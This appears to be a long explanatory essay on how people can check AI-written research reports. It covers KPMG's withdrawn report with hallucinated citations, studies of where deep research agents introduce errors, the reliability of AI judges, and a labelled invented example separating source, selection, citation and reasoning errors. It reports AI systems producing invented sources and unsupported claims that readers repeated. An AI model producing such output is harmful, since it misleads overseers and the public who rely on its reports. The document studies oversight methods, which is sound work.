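# Checking AI-written research reviews by judging sources and reasoning separately

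## What AI research syntheses are and why checking them is hard

A research synthesis is a text that draws conclusions from many sources, such as a literature review or a consultancy's survey of an industry. Since late 2024 AI companies have offered deep research agents, programs built around a large language model that write such texts on request. The user types a question, and the agent plans searches, reads what it finds and returns a structured report with citations. A typical run takes five to thirty minutes, according to *Deep Research Agents*, a review of the medical uses by Wong, Ong and colleagues. Someone then has to decide how far to rely on the report. This overseer may be a doctor, a civil servant or the partner who signs off a client report, and has usually not read the sources.

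### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with case studies of companies around the world that were said to be using AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, revealed the report's errors in an investigation titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero looked up all 45 citations and found that five accurately cited a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a paraphrased title or some other invented component, and 12 were too vague to match with any confidence.

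GPTZero also compared the sources with the case studies that cited them. Twelve sources supported what KPMG had written, seven supported it in part and 14 did not support it. GPTZero could not judge the other 12 because their citations were too vague. The accuracy of a citation and the support its source gave often did not match. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its case study, while six of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations led to a source that supported what KPMG had written.

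KPMG's report made specific false claims. It described AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company that recommend trips and predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The source for its claim about a Dutch telecoms company used "agents" to mean human employees. KPMG also wrote that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions, but cited an announcement about a lung cancer tool. The Financial Times asked the organisations concerned about several of these claims, in a story available on Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The bank UBS called the passage about itself "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said much the same. KPMG took the report down from some of its websites and opened an investigation.

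It is still unknown how much of the report an AI system wrote. GPTZero inferred that AI was involved from the pattern of errors and from its own detector, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. The report contains the errors whether or not that inference is right. The errors also spread, since trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had already repeated KPMG's findings, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing them to users.

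Similar cases continued through 2026. EY retracted a study over fake footnotes. In July, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reported made-up sources in PwC's Middle East publications, including a link whose address ended in the name of ChatGPT's website. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) covered an accusation that one Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

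Meanwhile the same firms were buying more AI. Weeks before KPMG withdrew its report, it announced that all 276,000 of its staff would get access to Anthropic's model Claude, and PwC signed its own deal that week (Fortune, 2026). According to GPTZero, some Accenture employees had been spending up to $1,000 a month on language models before the company limited many Claude accounts to $29 in the autumn of 2026. Accenture disputes that this is a strict limit. These figures cover every kind of office work, and nobody has published a count of how many research reports are produced this way. In science, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, describes one automated system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Doctors and medical researchers have tried deep research agents for literature reviews, guideline comparisons and patient information,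 though Wong and colleagues found little evidence yet from real clinical use.

### From a question to a footnoted report

Most deep research agents divide the work among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the research and writes the report. Searcher agents fetch and condense pages, and in many systems a researcher agent turns the results into notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a commercial product with a similar structure. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the arrangement to a game of telephone, because each agent mainly receives what the previous one passed on.

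The lead agent first breaks the user's question into smaller ones. It can lose a condition in the process, so someone who asks for full-time jobs may get a plan that looks for jobs of any kind. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six agents through entire runs. Among the five whose planning they could see, OpenAI's agent ignored the smallest share of the user's conditions, 4%, and Salesforce's ignored the largest, 28%. The researchers deliberately chose queries that agents tend to get wrong, so everyday rates are probably lower.

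The AI then searches and reads, usually in several rounds. In a 2025 account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic described search as "compression", in which subagents explore different parts of the question in parallel and condense what they find for the lead agent. The lead agent doesn't see what they leave out. Zhan and colleagues found that agents drew much more on material from early rounds than from late ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. Among groups of passages that all ranked high for relevance, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A point that many pages repeat is therefore more likely to reach the report than an equally relevant point that few pages make, even though the many pages may all be repeating one press release. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a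 related failure in which agents that find conflicting sources favor the one that appeared early or prominently and don't cross-check it.

The agents then write notes and use them to write a draft. To find out where errors enter, Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 research questions through each of three open-source systems and compared sampled sentences from every agent with that agent's input. They counted a mistake when the input did not support the sentence, or when the agent relied on uncited input or lost some of the citations. The percentages of sentences or extracts with a mistake were as follows.

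| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Chapters by a separate reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Lead agent's report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Copying from or summarising a single page is fairly safe. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, whereas AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages that a query returns, and there the rate rises to 62%. Merging sources seems to be the dangerous step, but the choice of model could also explain the difference. AI-Q uses a small model for note-taking and reserves a much stronger one for the lead agent, and Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same model in every role.

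In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors were traced to the lead agent, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the searcher did in its summaries or the researcher did in its notes. The method may account for part of that share. The tracing works backward from the finished report and stops at the first faulty step, so a mistake by the lead agent hides any earlier one.

Citations are the last step, and systems handle them differently. Some carry source markers from note to draft. In Anthropic's design, as summarised by the software vendor ZenML, a separate agent receives the findings after the research ends and works out where citations belong. A footnote added this way shows that a program matched a sentence with a document, but it is weaker evidence of what the writing agent relied on. Other systems had cruder faults. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal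 notes, which no reader can look up, and TrajectoryKit's lead agent repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

By the end, the cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's lead agent the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. This fits the telephone-game explanation, but each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the true gain could be smaller.

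### What an overseer can check

AI research syntheses are hard to check because they contain many claims and each one takes a long time to check. Zhan and colleagues had two people annotate 20 complete agent runs, which contained about 8,800 separate items, or 440 per run, counting plans and interim findings as well as the final text. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, graduate students needed about ten minutes per sentence just to check whether it matched its input, even with the relevant material in front of them. At that pace, a 200-sentence report would take 33 hours to check, more than sixty times as long as the agent needed to write it. To judge whether the cited study was any good, the overseer also has to read its methods, which can take hours for a single claim.

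Checking also requires expertise. KPMG's 45 citations covered banking, railways, hospitals and electricity supply in more than a dozen countries, and GPTZero could not settle 12 of them even with a purpose-built tool and an in-house expert. Overseers also rarely see the intermediate steps. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors because open-source systems keep logs of what each agent received. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the runs of commercial agents from their web pages, and Grok's page did not show the planning. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found a similar lack of records in a broader class of systems that carry out research. Of the 24 they examined, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a proof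 assistant can check every step of a formal proof. No such program exists for checking whether a body of studies supports a conclusion.

It is tempting to fall back on how the report reads. With a human author this has some value, since someone who writes clearly and documents every point has often done the work. The inference needs polish to be more common in accurate reports than in inaccurate ones. In terms of odds,

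odds of accuracy after seeing the polish = odds before × P(polish | accurate) / P(polish | inaccurate).

When a system produces fluent prose and dense footnotes whatever the content, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the odds hardly change. Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit, with 7% of its sentences supported, scored about as well on a standard measure of report quality as MS-Agent, with 29% supported. They also found that the change that improved AI-Q's citations left its quality score unchanged. Readers without specialist knowledge seem to do little better. In a test that Wong and colleagues describe, OpenAI's agent wrote a review of eye measurements as signs of disease elsewhere in the body. Non-experts could hardly tell it from human work, and its errors, which included trials that never took place, looked harmless to them. Wong and colleagues also asked the agent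 about markers that predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. It produced a referenced table in under eight minutes, and every citation proved correct, but a reader could not have known that from the table's appearance.

### Scalable oversight, AI judges and kappa

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. For example, a person might see only the passages that matter, or read one AI system's criticisms of another's report. Many of these methods rely on an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or checks another model's output. An AI judge can assess thousands of sentences cheaply, but somebody has to establish that its verdicts can be trusted, usually by comparing them with human verdicts on a sample.

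Raw agreement is a misleading yardstick for that comparison. Suppose two people each mark 80 of 100 sentences as sound and 20 as faulty, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 84 sentences, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Hirsch and colleagues, who used a small OpenAI model from 2025 as their judge, had people classify 50 sentences by hand. Two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.71. The judge reached 0.62 against the final human labels and matched them exactly on 76% of the sentences. This level of agreement is useful for comparing systems over hundreds of sentences, but less reassuring for an overseer whose decision depends on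 a single sentence. Even trained people looking at the same sentence and evidence did not always agree on what was wrong with it.

An overseer with such help still has to decide what to ask. The simplest option is to ask for one overall mark for the report. Another is to judge the sources and the reasoning separately, since a conclusion can fail because its sources are weak, incomplete or misreported, or because it does not follow from them. KPMG's passage on UBS cited a real article under its correct title, but the article did not describe AI agents, and a single mark for "citations" would have hidden that problem. However, separate judgments take more of the overseer's time, an impression of the source may influence the verdict on the reasoning, and someone must still combine the results to decide whether to rely on the report. The central question is whether, for the same effort, an overseer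 who judges sources and reasoning separately makes better decisions than one who gives the whole report a single mark.

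## Four kinds of error and the case for judging them separately

An overseer who wants to judge a review's sources separately from its reasoning has to know which errors belong to each. Three kinds of error concern the sources, which can be weak, missing or misreported, and the fourth is faulty reasoning.

### Definitions and tests

Suppose a source reports a finding, *f*. The review restates it as *r*, does the same for its other sources, and draws a conclusion, *C*, from all the restated findings. Each kind of error occurs at a different step, and a checker can test each step while holding the others fixed.

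*Source quality* is how believable a source's own finding is, regardless of how the review uses it. The checker ignores the review's reasoning, reads the source's methods and decides whether to believe *f*. A trial that lost half its participants is weak even if the review reports it accurately. The term is narrower than the certainty ratings of GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to grade all the evidence on an outcome together.

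*Selection* is which sources the review found, used and left out. To judge it, the checker assumes that every source in the review is right, that the review reports them all correctly and that *C* follows from them, then looks for relevant findings outside the review and adds them. If *C* no longer follows, the selection was at fault. Leaving out a paper does little harm if including it would have changed nothing.

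*Citation fidelity* is whether the cited source exists and contains what the review attributes to it, so that *r* matches *f*. It doesn't depend on whether *f* is true, so a review that accurately describes a fraudulent trial has perfect citation fidelity.

*Inferential quality* is how well the conclusion *C* follows from the sources, assuming that every source is right and that the review reports each one correctly. This includes whether the sources justify as much confidence in *C* as the review expresses.

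Hirsch and colleagues used the same approach. They checked each agent only against its own input, so a mistake already in that input did not count against an agent that passed it on faithfully.

Restating a source always involves a little reasoning, so it can be unclear whether a bad sentence is a misreport or a bad inference. Here, a sentence that reports what one source found counts as a matter of citation fidelity, and one that combines sources or goes beyond what any of them reported counts as an inference.

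### An invented review of falls

This example and all its numbers are invented. An AI agent writes a short review of whether a daily supplement prevents falls in people over 70. It finds six trials. In each, researchers gave the supplement to 500 people and a placebo to another 500, then recorded how many fell at least once in the following year.

| Trial | Fell, of 500 on the supplement | Fell, of 500 on placebo |
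|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 152 |
| B | 125 | 149 |
| C | 112 | 147 |
| D | 121 | 151 |
| E | 126 | 153 |
| F | 118 | 148 |
| Total | 720 of 3,000 (24%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) |

The review concludes that the supplement prevents falls in older people, since 24% of those who took it fell, compared with 30% of those who did not. In the sound version of the review, the trials are well run, no other trials exist, the figures match the published papers, and the participants are typical of people over 70. The gap of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Each of the four versions below states the same conclusion in the same words but contains one error.

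In the version with bad sources, the supplement smells of fish and the placebo does not, so most participants could tell which pill they were taking. The researchers counted falls by asking participants about the past year, and people who believed in the supplement may have forgotten a stumble or decided it didn't count. All six trials share this flaw. The review copies their figures correctly and includes every trial, and if 24% and 30% of the participants really fell, the conclusion follows. A checker has to read the methods sections to find the problem.

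In the version with bad selection, the six trials are excellent, but the agent has missed a seventh that is just as good and much larger. That trial had 9,000 people in each group, and 2,790 people taking the supplement fell, compared with 2,700 taking the placebo. Across all seven trials, 3,510 of 12,000 people taking the supplement fell (29.25%), compared with 3,600 of 12,000 taking the placebo (30%). The gap shrinks to 0.75 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The review and its six sources might not mention the missing trial at all.

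In the version with bad citation fidelity, the agent misread the papers for trials D, E and F, which print the placebo column first, and swapped the supplement and placebo figures. With the figures corrected, 807 people taking the supplement fell, compared with 813 taking placebo, a negligible difference. All six citations lead to real, relevant, well-run trials, so a checker who only confirms that the papers exist will approve the review.

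In the version with bad inference, every trial enrolled only people whose blood tests showed a deficiency. The review reports this but still concludes that the supplement prevents falls in "older people". If one older person in five has the deficiency, and the supplement does nothing for the other four, giving it to everybody would reduce the share who fall by about 1.2 points rather than six. (This assumes that both groups fall equally often without the supplement.) The trials are sound and complete and the review reports them correctly, but they don't support a conclusion about older people in general.

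| What is wrong | Check that finds it | What the checker has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could tell the pills apart | Source quality | The trials' methods |
| A large trial is missing | Selection | Papers that the review does not cite |
| Three trials have their columns swapped | Citation fidelity | The trials' results |
| Only people with a deficiency took part | Inferential quality | The review itself |

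An overseer who compares every figure with its source will catch the swapped columns but approve the other three faulty reviews. One who reads only the review can catch only the overgeneralisation, and only if the agent mentioned the deficiency.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and research

Logicians have long distinguished between whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One of its examples argues that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because the conclusion follows from false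 premises.

Inferential quality is judged the way a logician judges validity, by asking whether the review's conclusions would follow if its premises were true. Whether the premises are true depends on both source quality and citation fidelity. "Trial D found fewer falls on the supplement" is false if the agent swapped the columns. "People fell less on the supplement" may be false even if trial D reported it. A logician can treat both as false premises, but an overseer needs to know which error has occurred, because a misreport is easy to correct, while quoting a bad trial more carefully doesn't make its findings reliable.

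An invalid or unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Participants who could smell the fish may really have fallen less often, even if the review's argument for this fails. A failed check removes the review's reason for its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

The parallel fails because research reviews are rarely deductive. A deductive argument is either valid or invalid, but six trials can support a conclusion strongly, weakly or hardly at all. Informal logic, the study of everyday argument, has looser standards that fit reviews better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, many of its systems require premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to warrant it. Informal logic also includes "conductive" arguments, which combine individually indecisive reasons, such as a witness, a ballistics report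 and a threatening email in a murder case. Research reviews often combine evidence this way, so the inference must be strong enough to support the wording of the conclusion. The same six trials might justify "probably reduces falls" but not "prevents falls".

Form is also less help to the checker. According to the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on an argument's form, so a person can confirm that the toaster argument is valid without knowing anything about toasters. But suppose that all the participants in one version of the falls review had a deficiency, and that all those in another happened to be born in even-numbered years. Both reviews argue from people with a certain property to older people in general, so their arguments have the same form, but only the deficiency is a serious obstacle to that conclusion. The checker has to know something about supplements to see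 this, so checking reasoning still requires expertise even when it is separated from checking sources.

The most important difference concerns missing evidence. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when more are added, so true premises are enough and nobody has to ask what was left out. In ordinary reasoning, new evidence can remove a belief's justification, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains for beliefs in general. The selection of evidence therefore needs its own test.

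Philosophers call evidence that has this effect a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds, which John Pollock distinguished. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as the large missing trial in the falls review. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. The smell of fish is an example, because it makes the reported falls a poor guide to the real ones but gives no reason to think that the supplement fails.

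It is more useful to treat evidence about a particular source, such as a critical letter or a retraction notice, as part of judging that source, and to keep "selection" for missing evidence on the review's question. If somebody had published a letter about the smell and the agent never found it, that would then be an error in judging the source, though it could also be seen as a failure of selection because a relevant document is missing. With this division, the person who examines a trial's methods also looks for criticism of them.

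### Hard cases

The falls example was built so that each fault has an obvious home. Real reviews contain faults that are harder to place.

Suppose a trial of a supplement enrolled only people with a deficiency, measured their falls well and reported the figures honestly, but its discussion section recommended the supplement to everyone over 70. A review cites the trial for that recommendation. The citation is accurate, and the review's conclusion would follow if the recommendation were correct. This is therefore an error of source quality, even though the mistake in the trial report was one of reasoning, because inferential quality covers only the steps that the review itself takes.

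A checker therefore has to rate the particular finding that a review borrows. A single rating for the whole paper would be too generous to the discussion or too harsh on the results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that the sections of a paper serve different purposes, and that a statement in the discussion may be an interpretation rather than an observation. King wants a synthesis to separate observations, statistical analyses, the authors' hypotheses and the reviewing system's own conclusions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) used a simple version of this separation in its instructions, which required AI tools to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Such labels help a checker decide where to look, but they also need checking because an AI system writes them.

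Suppose ten papers are all competent analyses of the same group of 1,000 people. A review omits no relevant papers, reports all ten correctly, and concludes that the result is almost certain because ten studies agree. The error is in the inference, which treats the papers as independent. If ten independent studies each have a standard error of *s*, their average has a standard error of *s*/√10, or about a third of *s*. Averaging ten similar analyses of the same people leaves the standard error close to *s*. King likewise writes that independence matters more than the number of citations.

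This case shows a weakness in the test for inference. A checker who reads only the review may not know that the papers share their data, and would then approve the reasoning. To judge how findings combine, the checker also needs to know where they came from. If the review had called the papers "ten independent studies", that description would have been false, and the error would have been one of citation fidelity instead. This weakness matters for deep research agents because Zhan and colleagues found that such agents favour points that many pages repeat.

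A third difficulty is that a review may cite another review for a finding that neither author produced. King lists this among the ways a real citation can mislead. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking the claims in deep research reports, gives an actual example. An AI-written report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper that attributed this proposal to an earlier work. The AI checker looked at the cited paper and passed the sentence. A human expert checked the earlier work, found that it used existing language models without further training, and rejected the sentence.

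Under the definitions above, this is an error of source quality, because the citation was faithful and the cited paper was wrong about somebody else's work. It would be an error of citation fidelity if the report had named the earlier work and described it directly. The sentence would then attribute the finding to that work and would have to match what that work contains, whichever document the footnote pointed to. The practical rule for an overseer is to check the source that the sentence relies on, which is sometimes not the one in the footnote.

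In the last case, a review correctly reports a common mistake. Suppose every textbook claims that the supplement strengthens the thigh muscles, because they all rely on one old experiment with a badly calibrated machine. A review repeats the claim and cites five textbooks. It reports them accurately, they are representative, and its conclusion would follow if they were right. The fault is again in the quality of the sources, but a checker who rates textbooks by their reputation will miss it. Checking the claim against the wider literature would make matters worse, since the literature agrees with it. A checker can find the mistake only by going back to the original experiment.

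"Textbooks agree that the supplement strengthens muscle" is true, but "the supplement strengthens muscle" may not be, so it helps to judge the two claims separately. Gəruslu, Keleş and Değirmenci (2026) made a similar distinction in *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens*, a review of opinions about a qualification for software testers. They used ChatGPT's deep research feature to collect praise and criticism from blogs and forums, and people checked its output. They then planned a separate stage in which four independent experts would rate, on a five-point scale, how precise the praise was and how fair the criticism was. A review can accurately record testers' complaints without showing whether those complaints are justified.

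### DeepFact's three stages

Huang and colleagues instead divide errors by stage of research. Collection errors occur while gathering evidence, analysis errors while interpreting it, and generalization errors while extending it to a broader claim. They drew up a list of 22 errors after a pilot study of real deep research reports, and used it to plant false claims in a test of expert checkers. The table sorts all 22 by the four kinds of error defined above. Some placements are debatable, and a few would change with the wording of the faulty sentence.

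| | Collection | Analysis | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Outdated or retracted source | – | – |
| Selection | Omitted counter-evidence; biased sampling | Cherry-picked evidence | – |
| Citation fidelity | Invented source; finding credited to the wrong source | Distorted number; similar term swapped in | Dropped conditions |
| Inferential quality | Evidence from a different field or task | Cause inferred from correlation; separate studies blended; incompatible dates compared; incompatible measures combined; contradiction ignored; unjustified premise | Scope too wide; limited finding made absolute; false claim to cover all categories; trend projected forward; low starting point ignored; certainty from one study |

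Thirteen of the 22 errors on the list are inferential, and only one concerns whether a source is credible. The list has no entry for a trial with too few participants, a biased survey or a fabricated dataset. Selection errors appear under two stages because an agent can overlook contrary evidence while searching, or find it and then leave it out. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the agent, but an overseer with only the finished report usually cannot tell which happened and would apply the same remedy either way.

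The stages also separate errors that a single check would catch. Huang and colleagues illustrate each stage with a planted error. For collection, they swapped the names credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance genes in soil. For analysis, they changed a figure of about one such gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. For generalization, they altered a sentence describing a study of 245 people learning languages on Duolingo. The original listed perseverance among several factors linked to better listening scores, and the altered version made it the main factor. A checker could expose all three errors by comparing each sentence with the study it cites, so under the definitions used here all three are failures of citation fidelity.

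Some of the errors they found in unaltered reports are different. One report called reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The report based this claim on the method's ability to adapt and respond almost instantly. The expert who checked the claim agreed that the method had these strengths, but found little systematic comparison with the alternatives. Opening a cited paper would not have exposed the gap, because the error was in inferring from these strengths that the method was the most promising.

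Huang and colleagues also combine several checks in their verdicts. They label a sentence "supported" only if sources cover every factual element in it, any inference is transparent and valid, the evidence is sufficient and no equally credible source contradicts it. With this demanding standard, they catch errors that they would miss if they only compared the sentence with its footnote. But they can label a sentence "inconclusive" because it lacks a source, its reasoning is weak or the sources conflict, and those problems call for different responses. Their human checkers therefore also chose an error category for each unsupported claim, which recovers some of the information about why it failed.

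Other lists have similar overlaps. The one in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to the four kinds, with separate entries for invented evidence, unvetted data and gaps in coverage. But its entry for "citation decorrelation" covers sources that share keywords with a claim but give it no direct causal or logical support, which could mean a misreported source or a bad inference from a correctly reported one. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) uses the same term for apparently valid citations to papers that don't support the claim. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, "synthesis hallucination" means weakly grounded text that an agent produces when its evidence is incomplete, which could involve any of the four except perhaps source quality. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorts retrieval failures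 by what the agent was doing at the time, such as handling, integrating or verifying information. These lists were mostly made to diagnose agents, and they are more useful for that than for helping a reader decide what to believe.

### The case for separation

The argument for judging the four kinds of error separately has four premises:

1. The errors are distinct, so a review can contain any one of them without the others.
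2. People can judge each one without letting the others influence their verdict.
3. Each one needs a different check.
4. An overseer can recombine the results into a decision about how far to rely on the review.

If all four premises hold, separate judgments show the overseer where the fault is, which a single mark does not. An overseer who knows that the falls review has swapped columns can correct them and keep the rest, but one who knows that the trials themselves are flawed should stop relying on them. The premises don't show that this information is worth the time it takes to get.

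The falls review shows that the errors are distinct in principle, but the main objection is that in practice they may blur or occur together. Huang and colleagues found an example of blurring in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people had labelled as true or false. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", was labelled as supported. The study behind the label had found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease, but it had also found that carriers of a rare mutation had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, though with a wide margin of error. One checker could call the claim a misreport of the study and another could call it an overgeneralisation from it. A convention like the one above can settle such cases. Errors that occur together would be harder to deal with. If agents that misreport sources also tend to choose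 them badly and reason badly from them, then one overall mark would carry most of the information in four separate marks.

An objection to the premise about independent judgment is that few people can reliably keep the judgments separate. To judge the inference in the falls review, a checker who has just learned about the smell of fish must pretend not to know it. A respected journal may make weak reasoning look better, and a conclusion the checker dislikes may make good reasoning look worse. The toaster argument is a minor example, since it takes some effort to call it valid.

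*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a two-part form, which five experts used to judge AI-written answers in Icelandic. One part had seven yes-or-no questions about the whole answer, and the other let the expert flag individual sources as unfit and give a reason. The researchers separated the parts to find out whether a good answer can rest on a bad source. But the same experts filled in both parts, and the questions about the whole answer included whether it was accurate and drew on relevant sources, so the form didn't guarantee that they judged the answer and its sources separately.

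The errors need different checks. Gəruslu and colleagues matched 15 types of AI error with a remedy for each. For an invented blog post, the remedy was to open the link. For a wrong percentage, it was to redo the calculation in a spreadsheet. For a neglected type of source, it was to run extra searches, because opening links would not have found the missing sources. They based the plan on error types that ChatGPT listed when asked, so it is a sensible checklist rather than a count of what went wrong.

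The objection to this premise is that one stronger check might replace all four. An overseer could test a review's conclusion directly against the wider literature instead of examining how the review reached it. Huang and colleagues favour something close to this for individual claims, because a check limited to the review's own citations ignores uncited claims and fails when the cited source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. In the falls review, a fresh search would find the missing trial at once and might find criticism of the fishy pills. It would work less well in the version where everyone had a deficiency, because there are no trials of other people to compare with the conclusion. The overseer would have to notice that the reasoning goes beyond the evidence. A thorough direct check also takes at least as much searching as the original review did.

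The weakest premise may be that the four marks can be combined into one. There is no natural way to weigh them against each other, and averaging them is clearly wrong, because a review with perfect sources and citations is still useless if its conclusion doesn't follow. Multiplying the chances that each part is free of error seems more reasonable, but it assumes that the errors occur independently. Some faults also do less damage than they appear to. For example, some of the hallucinated citations in KPMG's report still led to a source that supported the text.

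The damage also depends on where in the review an error falls. Huang and colleagues used a five-point scale of importance to choose which claims to have checked. "Backbone" claims, whose removal would break a report's logic or invalidate its main message, were at the top, and background details that hardly affect it were near the bottom. A plain count of citation errors doesn't reflect these differences in importance. Swapping two figures in the falls review's introduction would lower its citation score as much as swapping the columns for one trial, although only the columns bear on whether the supplement works.

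## Grading the sources: GRADE and its relatives

Medical researchers have some of the most developed methods for judging evidence. The best known is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a procedure for rating how certain a reviewer can be about a treatment's effect on one outcome. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers use GRADE to qualify the findings of systematic reviews, which follow a planned search and explicit rules for including studies. Panels that write medical guidelines also use it. In 2025 the BMJ published the essentials as Core GRADE, a seven-part series led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University.

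GRADE doesn't judge a review's sources separately from its reasoning, as the falls review shows, so an overseer can't use a GRADE rating as the mark for the sources alone.

### From a question to a rating

Raters begin by framing the question. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, break it into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. In the falls review these are people over 70, the daily supplement, a placebo, and falling at least once in a year. Raters treat each outcome separately, because the evidence can be strong for one and weak for another. If they need a single rating across outcomes, they usually take the lowest among those critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

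Raters then decide what they want to be certain about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. Raters can ask whether the treatment has any effect, or whether its effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as important. "High certainty" therefore means confidence that the true effect lies on one side of the chosen threshold, not that the estimate is exact.

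In the sound version of the falls review, the fall rates of 24% and 30% give a risk ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.87. If 300 in every 1,000 people fall without the supplement, 60 fewer would fall with it, with an interval of 39 to 79 fewer. Suppose that 20 fewer per 1,000 is the smallest reduction older people would consider important. The estimated reduction is well above that, so raters would judge how certain they are that the supplement has an important benefit.

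Randomised trials start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies start at low certainty, because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment doesn't correct for. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

Risk of bias comes from flaws in the design or conduct of individual studies. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) have raters class each study as low or high risk with a checklist of safeguards, such as random allocation, blinding and complete follow-up. There is no agreed number of failures that makes a study high risk. Three reviews they describe used different thresholds: one failed item, two out of seven, and three out of eight. Raters then check how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled result, and usually lower the rating if it is more than about 55% or 65%, depending on the cut-off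 they choose.

If low-risk studies carry a good share of the weight, raters compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the high-risk trials suggested that treatment shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, and the low-risk trials suggested one day. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone and didn't change the rating. When the two groups agree, raters keep all the studies, because a missing safeguard can cause bias but doesn't always. For example, if only trials A and B had used the fishy pills, their combined risk ratio would be 0.81, compared with 0.80 in the other four trials, and the rating would stay high.

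Inconsistency is unexplained variation between studies. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) advise raters to look at how far apart the results are, which side of the threshold they fall on and whether their confidence intervals overlap. They recommend caution with I², a popular measure of inconsistency, because it can mislead. The six falls trials have risk ratios between 0.76 and 0.84, all on the same side of the threshold, so raters would see no problem.

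Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, consider most differences between patients harmless, because relative effects seldom vary much from one group to another. But there are serious exceptions, such as certain antibody drugs for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that these drugs reduced deaths, but the virus then changed, and laboratory work suggested that the antibodies no longer neutralised it well. A World Health Organization panel later recommended strongly against the drugs, although nobody had found fault with the trials.

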